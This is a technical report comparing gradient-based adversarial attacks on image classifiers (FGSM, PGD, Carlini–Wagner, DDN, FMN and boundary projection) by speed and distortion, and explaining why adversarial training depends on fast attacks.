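# Speed versus distortion in adversarial attacks, and why adversarial training needs fast attacks

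## Attacks, distortion and the cost of a gradient

An adversarial attack changes an input slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. The changed input is called an adversarial example, and the size of the change is its distortion. In images, the distortion can be too small for a person to see. Most attacks on neural networks work in steps, and taking more steps usually produces a smaller distortion. Someone altering a single image can wait for those extra steps, but adversarial training needs a faster attack. This defence runs an attack on every training example at every pass through the data and trains the model on the results. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) therefore argued in *Walking on the Edge* that an attack's speed matters as well as its distortion, and studied the trade-off between them.

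A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores are equal, so an attack has to move x across it.

This report uses two measures of distortion. For a change δ = (δ1, …, δn), the Euclidean or ℓ2 norm is its length, √(δ1² + … + δn²), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest |δi|. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows the brightness of every pixel to change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Neither norm reflects very well how noticeable a change is to people, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, but both are easy to compute and compare.

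The attacks here are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network and can compute gradients through it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box attacks as those where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and says the main reason to study them is to test a system against a worst-case adversary. Full knowledge is a strong assumption for attacks on a deployed product, but it always holds in adversarial training because the person training the model also runs the attack.

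### Two attack problems

Let L(x, y) be the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct label y falls. A fixed-radius attack sets a limit ε in advance and looks for the most damaging change within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-distortion attack sets no limit and looks for the smallest change that flips the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to prediction(x + δ) ≠ y

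In both problems the changed pixels must stay between 0 and 1. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines the classifier's robustness at x as the minimum distortion there. If that minimum is d, no fixed-radius attack with ε below d can succeed, however long it runs.

One can turn a fixed-radius attack into a minimum-distortion attack by running it at several values of ε and keeping the smallest one that succeeds, but each extra value requires another run. A minimum-distortion attack finds a distance for each input in a single run, and those distances determine the result at any ε.

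### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, is the cheapest attack on the fixed-radius problem under the ℓ∞ norm:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L, written g below, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The rule follows from treating the loss as linear near x, so that a change δ raises it by about g1δ1 + … + gnδn. Each term depends on only one pixel, so if |δi| ≤ ε, the best choice for δi is ε times the sign of gi. Together these choices raise the loss by about ε(|g1| + … + |gn|). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the same result from Hölder's inequality for a family of norms. Under the ℓ2 norm, the best change is ε · g/‖g‖, a step of length ε along the gradient.

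FGSM needs one gradient computation: a forward pass through the network to get the loss, and a backward pass to get its derivatives. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient before each one:

x_{k+1} = Π( x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k, y)) )

The projection Π returns the result to the nearest allowed point. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it clips each coordinate of the change to between −ε and ε. The ℓ2 version of PGD steps along g/‖g‖ instead of the gradient's sign, and shrinks the change to length ε if it is longer. Both versions discard the gradient's magnitude because, according to Zhang and colleagues, the usual loss is almost flat deep inside a class region, so an attack that moved in proportion to the raw gradient would barely move.

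Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from a random point within the allowed radius. For training on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, they took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they took 7 steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. In both cases the steps add up to more than ε, which leaves the attack some room to change direction.

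### A linear example

A classifier with two inputs and two classes can show how the choice of step affects distortion. Its score is f(x) = x1 + 7·x2 − 10, and the sign of f determines the class. The boundary is the line x1 + 7·x2 = 10, and the attack starts at the origin, where f = −10.

The gradient of f is w = (1, 7) everywhere, with ℓ2 length √50. The shortest path to a straight boundary is perpendicular to the boundary, along the gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give this step as −f(x)·w/‖w‖², which here is (10/50)·(1, 7) = (0.2, 1.4) and has length 10/√50 ≈ 1.41.

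A sign step moves both coordinates equally, to (ε, ε). It raises the score by 8ε, so it needs ε = 1.25 to reach the boundary. Its ℓ2 length is then 1.25·√2 ≈ 1.77, which is 25% longer than necessary. It is still the best possible step under the ℓ∞ norm, since its largest coordinate is 1.25, compared with 1.4 for the perpendicular step. An attack built for one norm can therefore look wasteful simply because it is measured under another.

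For a linear score with n inputs and no zero weights, the sign step is longer than the shortest step that changes the score by the same amount by a factor of √n·‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The factor is 1 if all the weights have the same magnitude. It approaches √n if one weight is much larger than the rest, because the sign step moves every pixel equally, including those that barely affect the score. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the factor can approach about 55. But with weights drawn from a bell curve, it settles near 1.25 for any large n, and it is much larger only when the weights are very uneven in magnitude.

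Dimension also helps the attacker separately from this gap. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that if a linear model's n weights have average magnitude m, a sign step of size ε changes its score by εmn. Each pixel changes by only ε, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, so an invisible change can be enough to alter the prediction.

On real networks, the measured gap is larger than 25%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that FGSM's changes were about five times as long as those of their own iterative attack, and more than ten times as long on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Part of the gap comes from how they set ε rather than from the direction of the step. They gave FGSM a single ε for each network, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of the images, so images close to the boundary were distorted far more than necessary.

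### Why a curved boundary calls for repeated steps

When the score is linear, one gradient computation is enough to determine the attack. Now suppose the score is f(x) = x1 + 7·x2 − x2² − 10. Its value and gradient at the origin are the same as before, so an attack that uses only those will take the same step, to (0.2, 1.4). The score there is −1.96, so the label does not change. A sign step with ε = 1.25 also fails to change it.

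DeepFool corrects for this by computing the gradient again at the new point, stepping to the boundary that this gradient predicts, and repeating. In the example, the score goes from −10 to −1.96, then about −0.20, then about −0.003. Three gradient computations bring the input practically onto the boundary, about 1.92 from the origin, while the nearest boundary point is about 1.91 away. A small excess like this is typical, because each step is computed only to reach the boundary and nothing in the rule pulls the result back towards the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee the smallest change. Removing the excess takes more gradient computations.

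Researchers partly disagree about how curved real networks are. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. The success of their one-step attack, FGSM, supports this explanation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and the test counted how many pieces a straight path crosses. Paths in the FGSM direction crossed significantly more pieces than paths in random directions, and an input and its FGSM example lay on different pieces.

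These findings are compatible because a gradient can point in a harmful direction and still give a poor estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. The radius also matters. Mądry and colleagues observed that for small ε the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to land near the examples that PGD finds. Over a larger radius, the boundary can curve more. Even then, they saw PGD's loss level off after a small number of steps, at similar values from many random starting points, so extra steps can stop helping quite early, at least when the radius is fixed.

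### What a training attack costs

Goodfellow and colleagues designed FGSM with training in mind. Earlier work had already trained networks on adversarial examples, but had found each one with a slow constrained optimisation, which made extensive experiments impractical. Mądry and colleagues later wrote adversarial training as one problem inside another. With θ for the weights of the network, it is

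minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_θ(x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the fixed-radius attack problem. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. In practice, each training step runs an attack on a batch of examples, holds the resulting inputs fixed, and updates the weights to lower the loss on them.

Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the attack finds the exact maximum and the loss is smooth. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for these networks, though the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. The quality of the training therefore depends on how good the approximate attack is. Training with multi-step PGD has produced models that withstand strong attacks, but it takes many times the usual computation. Training with a one-step attack sometimes collapses.

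A weight update needs one gradient computation, and a K-step attack adds K more, for a total of K + 1. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the same count. With a 7-step attack, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 350,000 gradient computations for the attack and 50,000 for the updates. A one-step attack only doubles the number of gradient computations, so *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) counts one pass of FGSM training as two passes of ordinary training.

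The K computations are also sequential. PGD needs the gradient at x_k to compute x_{k+1}, and training cannot update the weights until PGD has computed the last gradient. Extra processors can attack more images in parallel, but they do not reduce the number of sequential steps.

The overhead of adversarial training is somewhat lower when measured in arithmetic rather than gradient computations. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) counts the arithmetic in units of one forward pass. An ordinary update takes about 3 units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass, which computes gradients for both the weights and the layers' inputs. An attack step can skip the weight gradients, so its backward pass takes only about 1 unit and the whole step about 2. Ten steps therefore take 20 units, and the training loss used in that work, which compares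 the network's outputs on the clean and the attacked image, brings the total to 27, or nine times an ordinary update. By the same arithmetic, a K-step attack followed by a plain update takes 2K + 3 units, so the total still grows linearly with K. For ten steps, it is a little under eight times the computation of an ordinary update.

### Measuring success, distortion and cost

Evaluations use only the test inputs that the classifier labels correctly without an attack. The success rate is the share of these inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example. The mean distortion is the average size of the change to the input, taken over successful attacks only, because a failed attack produces no adversarial example to measure.

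Because mean distortion is computed only over successful attacks, it can be misleading when reported alone. Suppose one attack succeeds on five inputs out of ten, with a distortion of 1 on each. A second attack gets the same results on those five and also succeeds on the other five, with a distortion of 3 on each. The second attack does at least as well on every input, but its mean distortion is 2, while the first attack's is 1. Comparing mean distortions is useful only when the attacks have nearly equal success rates.

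The curve of success against distortion avoids the problem. For every distance D, it gives

P(D) = (number of successes with distortion at most D) / N

The curve rises from 0 to the overall success rate, and the attack with the higher curve at a given D is the better one at that radius. At radius ε, robust accuracy equals the accuracy without attack times 1 − P(ε). A model with 90% ordinary accuracy and P(ε) = 0.4 therefore has a robust accuracy of 54% against that attack, and possibly less against a better one. Distortion also matters for training at a fixed ε, because an attack that needs needlessly large perturbations to reach the decision boundary will often reach it only outside the permitted radius, and the network then trains on inputs it already classifies correctly.

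Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet results illustrate the effect of extra gradient computations. FGSM succeeded on 88% of images with a mean ℓ2 distortion of 9.18. The iterated sign method (PGD without the random start) succeeded on all of them with a mean distortion of 4.90 after 20 gradient computations, and using 100 did not reduce the distortion further. For the ℓ2 version of PGD, however, going from 20 to 100 computations raised the success rate from 63% to 100% and reduced the mean distortion from 3.63 to 1.85. The number of steps needed evidently depends on the attack as well as the network.

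These comparisons count gradient computations, which is fairer than counting seconds because seconds depend heavily on software and hardware. The forward and backward passes account for most of the work in each step, yet when Zhang and colleagues timed 100 steps of five attacks on ImageNet, the averages ranged from 1.08 to 1.53 seconds per image. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attack implementations, reports a larger gap between two near-identical iterated sign attacks on CIFAR-10 models. Each used about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, but one took 692 seconds in the Foolbox library and the other took 282 seconds in AdvLib.

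Step counts can also mislead, since some attacks restart several times and some implementations make two backward passes per step. Cinà and colleagues therefore count queries, where each forward or backward pass is one query. Weighting the two equally is reasonable for attacks, whose backward passes take about as much compute as their forward passes. Counts also differ in whether they include the search over ε. Zhang and colleagues list FGSM at a single gradient computation, which covers one run at one radius. The AttackBench figures include the search, so they list FGSM at about 40 forward and 20 backward passes on CIFAR-10.

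## From the Carlini–Wagner attack to Decoupled Direction and Norm

Projection easily keeps a fixed-radius attack within its limit. Minimum-distortion attacks are harder to compute because no simple operation moves an input to the nearest point with a different label. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes this problem as NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers and too computationally demanding to solve exactly for large networks. Gradient-based attacks therefore approximate the solution, and much of the difference in their speed comes from how they balance keeping the change small against changing the label.

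### The Carlini–Wagner loss

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the constraint into a penalty. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · m(x′)

over the changed input x′. The margin m compares the network's logits, which are its raw class scores before it converts them to probabilities. With Z_i for the logit of class i and y for the correct label, the version that accepts any wrong label is

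m(x′) = max( Z_y(x′) − max_{i≠y} Z_i(x′), 0 )

The margin is positive as long as the network predicts y, and becomes zero once another class scores at least as high. The weight c sets how much a unit of margin counts relative to a unit of squared distortion. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack substitutes x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, which can take any value. The search uses Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step sizes.

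Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties. On MNIST, cross-entropy, which had been the most common choice, gave changes about a quarter larger than the logit margin. They attribute the gap to how each penalty's gradient varies between an image and its adversarial example. Logits change almost linearly between the two, so the margin's gradient stays about the same size and one value of c can suit the whole search. Probabilities follow an S-shaped curve, so the cross-entropy gradient varies widely, averaging about 2^-20 at the original image and 2^-1 at the closest adversarial example. A weight large enough to start the search is then hundreds of thousands of times too large near the boundary.

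Because the Carlini–Wagner attack works with logits, it also succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on a softened version of its own outputs. Distillation had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that distillation made the logits so large that the probabilities rounded to 0 or 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, which left several of those attacks with a gradient of exactly zero.

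### Why one weight cannot suit every image

The earlier linear classifier, with score x1 + 7·x2 − 10, has a margin of 10 at the origin, where the attack starts. The margin falls fastest along w = (1, 7). For a small weight c, the loss has its minimum at δ = (c/2)·w, short of the boundary, so the attack fails however long it runs. It can succeed only if c is at least 0.4. For any linear margin the threshold is 2d/‖w‖, where d is the distance to the boundary and ‖w‖ is the steepness of the margin. Both d and ‖w‖ vary between images, so the right weight does too.

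For any c above the threshold, the exact minimum lies on the boundary, so c would not matter if the optimiser had unlimited steps, but it matters a lot when steps are few. Suppose the attack uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. With c = 0.5, just above the threshold, it takes 80 steps to reach the boundary. With c = 40, it crosses in one step but moves the input twice as far as necessary. The margin is then zero, so only the distortion term acts, and it takes another 34 steps to bring the input back to the boundary. Soon after, the input crosses back, the margin becomes positive, and the large weight pushes the input past the boundary again. Zhang and colleagues describe the same oscillation in the real attack.

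On a curved boundary, a large weight c can also make the search end at a worse point because, as Carlini and Wagner observed, the first steps follow the steepest decrease in the penalty without accounting for distance. In their MNIST tests, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but with more distortion. The smallest weight that succeeded gave a distortion within 5% of the best over all weights in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

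The attack therefore runs a binary search over c and repeats the optimisation for each value, using up to 10,000 Adam steps. Most of those steps are a precaution, since Adam came within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 steps 92% of the time. Carlini and Wagner considered the attack fast enough for a real attacker because no image took more than a few minutes. But it was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and they named adversarial training as one reason to care about run time.

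Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, measured how much the best weight varies. On MNIST it ranged from 2^-11 to 2^5, a factor of more than 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed larger weights, which fits the threshold above, since their boundaries are further from the images. This makes it hard to choose a weight for an attack used in training, because the network changes at every update and a weight that works at the start may be too small later.

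### How DDN works

Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), the attack that Rony and colleagues proposed, has no weight to choose. It uses the gradient only to choose a direction, and sets the distance with a simple rule based on whether the current image already fools the network. The attack starts at x_0 = x with a radius of ε_0 = 1. Step k does the following:

1. Compute the gradient g of the cross-entropy loss at x_{k−1}. The forward pass also reveals whether the network misclassifies x_{k−1}.
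2. Move a distance α along the gradient. The change is now u = (x_{k−1} − x) + α · g/‖g‖.
3. Update the radius. If the network misclassified x_{k−1}, set ε_k = (1 − γ) · ε_{k−1}. Otherwise set ε_k = (1 + γ) · ε_{k−1}.
4. Rescale the change to exactly that radius: x_k = x + ε_k · u/‖u‖.
5. Clip every pixel value to between 0 and 1, and round it to the nearest of the 256 levels in an image file.

After K steps, the attack returns the closest misclassified image it has produced. Each step takes one gradient computation.

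Line 2 divides g by its length, as the ℓ2 version of PGD also does. This deals with the weakness of cross-entropy that caused problems for the penalty approach. The step length α starts at 1 and falls along a cosine curve to 0.01, allowing large changes of direction early and small corrections later.

DDN differs from PGD mainly in line 4. PGD's projection never lengthens a change, whereas DDN puts every change on the sphere of radius ε_k, so it lengthens short ones too. DDN can be seen as PGD with a radius that grows and shrinks to follow the decision boundary.

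The rounding in line 5 matters because it can erase small changes. An ImageNet image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. A change of length 1, spread evenly, alters each value by 0.49 of a brightness level, and rounding would erase it. Real changes are uneven, so part of each survives, but an attack that rounds only at the end can still lose its adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner rounded at the end and, where necessary, repaired the attack with a greedy search that changed one pixel value at a time. DDN rounds at every step, so later steps can compensate.

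### What 100 steps can reach and 20 cannot

Rony and colleagues derived γ from the smallest change an 8-bit image allows, which is one value altered by one level. Its length is 1/255, and because of the rounding, a radius below 1.5/255 ≈ 0.0059 is small enough to produce it. K successes in a row shrink the radius from 1 to (1 − γ)^K, so the attack needs

(1 − γ)^K < 0.0059

For K = 100 this gives γ ≈ 0.05, the value they used on all three datasets.

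For the linear classifier, whose boundary is 1.414 from the origin, the first gradient already gives the right direction, so only the radius has to adjust. It grows by 5% a step and crosses the boundary at the eighth step, at 1.477. The next step shrinks it by 5%, back inside the boundary, and the one after expands it to 1.474. Each such pair of steps multiplies the radius by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ² = 0.9975. The excess distortion falls from 4.5% at step 8 to 2.9% at step 20 and about 0.1% at step 42, so even in this easiest case, most of the steps are needed to remove the last few per cent.

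A more basic limitation is that in 20 steps the radius can fall only to about 0.40 and rise only to 1.05^20 ≈ 2.65. The lower limit is 1.05 × 0.95^19 ≈ 0.40, rather than 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36, because the attack starts from the unmodified image, which counts as a failure and always makes the first update an increase. Apart from small effects of clipping and rounding, DDN cannot report a distortion below about 0.40 in 20 steps, even if the boundary is much closer.

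Zhang and colleagues ran DDN with these settings for 20 and 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, every attack succeeded, but the mean distortion was 0.63 with 20 steps and 0.21 with 100. The second figure is well below what 20 steps can reach, because shrinking the radius from 1 to 0.21 takes 31 successes in a row. On ImageNet, the mean distortion was 1.18 with 20 steps and 0.43 with 100.

On MNIST, DDN's success rate was 82% with 20 steps and 100% with 100. The upper limit of 2.65 on the radius explains only some of the failures. With 100 steps, DDN found adversarial examples within a distance of 2 for 87% of the images, so at most 13% needed a larger radius, but 18% failed with 20 steps. In the other failures, 20 gradients probably did not give a good enough direction.

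In a short run with a constant γ, a larger γ extends the reach but reduces precision. The same inequality with K = 20 gives γ ≈ 0.23, so each update changes the radius by almost a quarter, and each pair of steps near the boundary changes it by about 5%.

### DDN compared with Carlini–Wagner

Rony and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset, counting any wrong label as a success. They ran the full Carlini–Wagner attack with nine values of the weight and up to 10,000 steps for each. They also ran it with a total of 100 steps, either all with a single weight or 25 with each of four weights. The table gives mean ℓ2 distortions, with the computation required on ImageNet in the last two columns. All success rates were at least 99.4%.

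| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Gradient computations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 1.396 | 0.154 | 0.469 | 21,309 | 127,756 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 1 × 100 | 1.592 | 0.173 | 0.986 | 48 | 287 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 4 × 25 | 1.738 | 0.192 | 1.581 | 63 | 379 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.456 | 0.150 | 0.383 | 100 | 594 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.424 | 0.148 | 0.362 | 1,000 | 5,934 |

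On ImageNet, DDN with 100 steps took 594 seconds to attack all 1,000 images, while the full Carlini–Wagner attack took 127,756 seconds, or more than 35 hours. DDN's mean distortion was also lower, at 0.383 versus 0.469. Both attacks took about six seconds per gradient computation for the whole set, so DDN was faster only because it needed fewer of them. DDN failed on four images at 100 steps. With 300 steps it succeeded on all 1,000 with a mean distortion of 0.375, so those failures don't explain its lower mean.

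The size of DDN's lead in distortion on ImageNet is less certain than its speed. Carlini and Wagner had reported a mean distortion of 0.32 for untargeted attacks on the same network architecture, lower than either attack's figure in the table. The numbers are not directly comparable, because Carlini and Wagner used different images and Rony and colleagues ran their own port of the attack. Still, the port may have understated how well the slower attack can perform.

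On MNIST, Carlini–Wagner kept a small advantage. Its mean distortion was 1.396, while DDN's was 1.456 with 100 steps and 1.424 with 1,000. To achieve about 4% less distortion than 100-step DDN, Carlini–Wagner needed about 54,000 gradient computations, 540 times as many. That much computation may be reasonable for measuring the exact robustness of one small network, but it is clearly too much for an attack used in training.

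Limiting Carlini–Wagner to 100 steps shows how much it depends on a long search. Its mean distortion on ImageNet was then 2.6 times DDN's when it tried a single weight and 4.1 times when it tried four, even though Rony and colleagues had searched for its best learning rate and weight on each dataset while keeping DDN's settings fixed. The supplement to their paper lists a weight of 1 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10 in the single-weight runs. However, the attack stopped early on ImageNet, after an average of 48 gradient computations, so it did not use all 100 steps.

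Zhang and colleagues found similar results with their own settings. On ImageNet, 100 Carlini–Wagner steps gave a mean distortion of 1.70 when split over five weights and 2.57 with a single weight, compared with 0.43 for DDN. They concluded that no single weight could work for all ImageNet images.

Attacks that aim for a particular wrong label need more steps. When Rony and colleagues chose the hardest target for each MNIST image, Carlini–Wagner with 100 steps and one weight succeeded 31.7% of the time, while DDN succeeded every time. On ImageNet, averaged over 100 random targets per image, DDN's mean distortion was 1.03 with 100 steps, slightly worse than the 0.96 that Carlini and Wagner had published. With 300 steps, it fell to 0.90.

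In untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts, running DDN for more steps reduces distortion only slightly. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps lowered the mean distortion by about 2% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. DDN may still miss the true minimum, because a longer run can settle near the same poor point on the decision boundary. On an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD, DDN's mean distortion was 1.84 with 1,000 steps, but taking the best result for each image from DDN, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool lowered the mean to 1.69.

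At 100 steps, DDN was also fast enough for Rony and colleagues to use in adversarial training, though each weight update then needs 100 extra gradient computations.

### Fast Minimum-Norm: the adaptive radius in other norms

DDN works only for the ℓ2 norm. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), Pintor, Brendel and colleagues trace this limitation to line 4, where DDN forces every change to have length exactly ε. In norms that favour sparse changes, this stops the attack from exploring nearby points to find a good direction. Their attack, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), allows any change with norm up to ε and projects only larger ones. It works with the ℓ2, ℓ∞, ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and ℓ0 (the number of values changed) norms. For ℓ0, the projection keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero.

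FMN also changes how the radius starts. Until it finds its first adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary by treating the margin as linear:

ε_k = ‖δ_{k−1}‖ + L/‖∇L‖_q

Here L is the difference between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit, and the gradient is measured in the dual of the attack's norm. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. In the linear example, L = 10 and the gradient has entries of size 1 and 7, so the formula immediately gives the exact distances, 10/√50 ≈ 1.41 for ℓ2 and 10/8 = 1.25 for ℓ∞. DDN needed eight steps to grow its radius that far, and would have needed more if the boundary had been further away.

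Once FMN has found an adversarial example, it shrinks or expands the radius much as DDN does, but with a γ that decays. In Pintor and colleagues' tests, γ started at 0.05 or 0.3 and fell to 0.0001. The decay lets the radius move quickly at first and settle precisely later. After a success, FMN never sets the radius above the smallest distortion found so far.

FMN's biggest gains were in ℓ1. Pintor and colleagues tested seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, most of them adversarially trained, and allowed each attack 1,000 queries (forward passes). They counted each failure as an infinite distortion when computing medians, so an attack could not improve its score by failing on difficult images. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, with settings tuned separately for each image, FMN's median ℓ1 distortion was 3.04, compared with 3.75 for the best competitor, an attack by Brendel and Bethge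 that starts from an image of another class and follows the decision boundary towards the original image.

FMN and DDN performed similarly in ℓ2. On the same network, the median distances were 0.61 for FMN and 0.64 for DDN with per-image tuning, and 0.67 and 0.66 with one setting for all images. On an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, DDN did clearly better, with a median of 0.79 against FMN's 0.94 under per-image tuning. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hindered FMN's first steps. A linear estimate of the distance is probably least reliable in those conditions.

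FMN usually needed fewer than 100 queries to get within 10% of its own final distortion. On the Mądry CIFAR-10 network it needed 48 in ℓ1, 28 in ℓ2 and 22 in ℓ∞. On the provably robust MNIST network it needed 631 in ℓ1 and 190 in ℓ2, compared with 474 for DDN in ℓ2. So a step count that is enough for one network can be far too low for another, even with the same attack and norm.

Pintor and colleagues also compared FMN with PGD at fixed radii on two ImageNet networks. On ResNet18 with an ℓ2 limit of 0.15, FMN succeeded on 65.8% of images and PGD on 61.7%. In ℓ∞, FMN succeeded on 55.2% and PGD on 51.0% on ResNet18, and the two tied on VGG16. A minimum-distortion attack can thus match or beat a fixed-radius attack at finding adversarial examples within a given radius.

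The ℓ∞ norm remained the most difficult case for FMN. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, therefore made FMN's loss, optimiser and step schedule adjustable and tuned them for each network, using 32 trial runs per configuration. At the standard radius, the tuned attack found more adversarial examples than APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, on seven of nine CIFAR-10 networks and all three ImageNet networks.

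It was also faster at finding minimum distortions, taking about 5 seconds compared with about 20 for APGD with a binary search over the radius. The 5 seconds don't include tuning, which took about 263 seconds per configuration and must be repeated for each new network. That tuning time is acceptable for a thorough evaluation of a finished network, but in adversarial training the tuned settings could soon be out of date.

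Recent attacks still use the adaptive radius. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built groups of complementary minimum-distortion attacks by repeatedly adding whichever run improved the results most per query. The ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ groups include FMN, though in ℓ1 its main run received only 100 queries of a total of at least 4,000. The ℓ2 group includes neither FMN nor DDN. However, the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ groups all include a new minimum-distortion version of APGD, which takes its initial radius from a linear estimate of the boundary and then, like FMN, shrinks it after a success and expands it after a failure.

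## Boundary projection: reach the boundary first, then reduce the distortion

DDN changes its radius by 5% per step, so it needs many steps when its starting radius is far from the right one. Zhang and colleagues designed boundary projection (BP) to work with as few as 20 gradient computations. BP first crosses the decision boundary as quickly as it can, even if this distorts the image more than necessary. It then uses the remaining steps to move along the boundary towards the original image. They claim that BP improves on existing attacks "by a large margin". Their most striking result is on ImageNet, where BP reached a mean distortion of 0.35 in 20 steps, while DDN reached 0.43 in 100.

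### Where earlier attacks lose steps

Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks waste steps by oscillating across the boundary. Carlini–Wagner does this when its weight is large, and DDN does it by design. In the linear example, DDN crossed the boundary on more than 30 consecutive steps.

These crossings help locate the boundary, but they do much less to find the point on it nearest the original image. Suppose the original image is at the origin, the boundary is the horizontal line x2 = 2.9, and an attack has reached (4, 3). The change has length 5, although the nearest boundary point, (0, 2.9), is only 2.9 from the origin. Almost all the excess is horizontal, while the gradient is vertical, so a step along the gradient cannot remove it. DDN drifts sideways because it rescales the change after each gradient step, but BP calculates the sideways move directly.

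BP treats the boundary as a manifold, a surface that looks flat at close range. Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as a counterpart to PGD, which searches for the highest loss at a fixed distortion. BP instead searches for the lowest distortion while keeping the loss roughly constant.

### Stage 1: crossing the boundary

Let ĝ = g/‖g‖ be the direction of the loss gradient at the current image x_k. BP starts at x_0 = x and repeats

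x_{k+1} = x_k + α · γ_k · ĝ

until the label changes, keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. The factor γ_k rises steadily from a minimum value towards 1, so the steps get longer.

With α = 2 and a minimum γ of 0.7, the first step is about 1.4 long. That is four times the mean distortion BP eventually reaches on ImageNet in 20 steps, so the first stage often goes much too far. But this stage is short. On ImageNet it takes an average of 3 steps out of 20, or 8 out of 100, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it takes 7.

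To choose the two settings, Zhang and colleagues tried 36 combinations of values, running BP for 20 steps on training images with each one. The success rate was close to 1 for every combination, and the mean distortion was generally stable when the minimum γ was at most 0.8. BP can therefore use the same settings on all three datasets, and it doesn't have to search for a weight as Carlini–Wagner does.

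Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *RoBIC*, a benchmark for robustness, still considered a fixed α a weakness. They argued that it must be too large for images near the boundary and too small for those further away. Their variant of BP sets α separately for each image, using the same linear estimate of distance as DeepFool:

α = L(x) / ( ‖∇L(x)‖ · (γ_1 + … + γ_κ) )

In this formula, L is a loss that falls to zero at the boundary, like the Carlini–Wagner margin, and κ is a third of the iteration budget, rounded down. If the loss were linear, the first κ steps would add up to exactly the distance to the boundary. In the linear example, that distance is 1.41. A budget of 20 gives κ = 6, so the steps would average about 0.24, and the attack would reach the boundary without overshooting.

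### Stage 2: moving along the boundary

The second stage also computes one gradient per step, and its update rule depends on whether the current image is adversarial. Let δ = x_k − x be the current change and r = δ·ĝ its component along the gradient.

If the network misclassifies x_k, BP tries to shorten the change without altering the loss. It sets a smaller target distortion, ε = γ_k · ‖δ‖, and considers the plane through x_k at right angles to ĝ. To a first approximation, the loss is constant on this plane, so an image that moves within it should stay adversarial. The point of the plane closest to the original image is v = x + r·ĝ. BP moves from x_k straight towards v, and stops where the distortion equals ε:

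z = v + √(ε² − r²) · (x_k − v)/‖x_k − v‖

If no point on the plane is within ε of x, BP moves to v.

In the example above, x_k = (4, 3) and ĝ = (0, 1), so r = 3 and v = (0, 3). With γ_k = 0.8, the target distortion falls from 5 to 4. The horizontal coordinate becomes √(16 − 9) ≈ 2.65, and the new image is (2.65, 3), which is still adversarial because it is above the boundary at 2.9. Shrinking the change by 20% would have given (3.2, 2.4), which is back in the original class.

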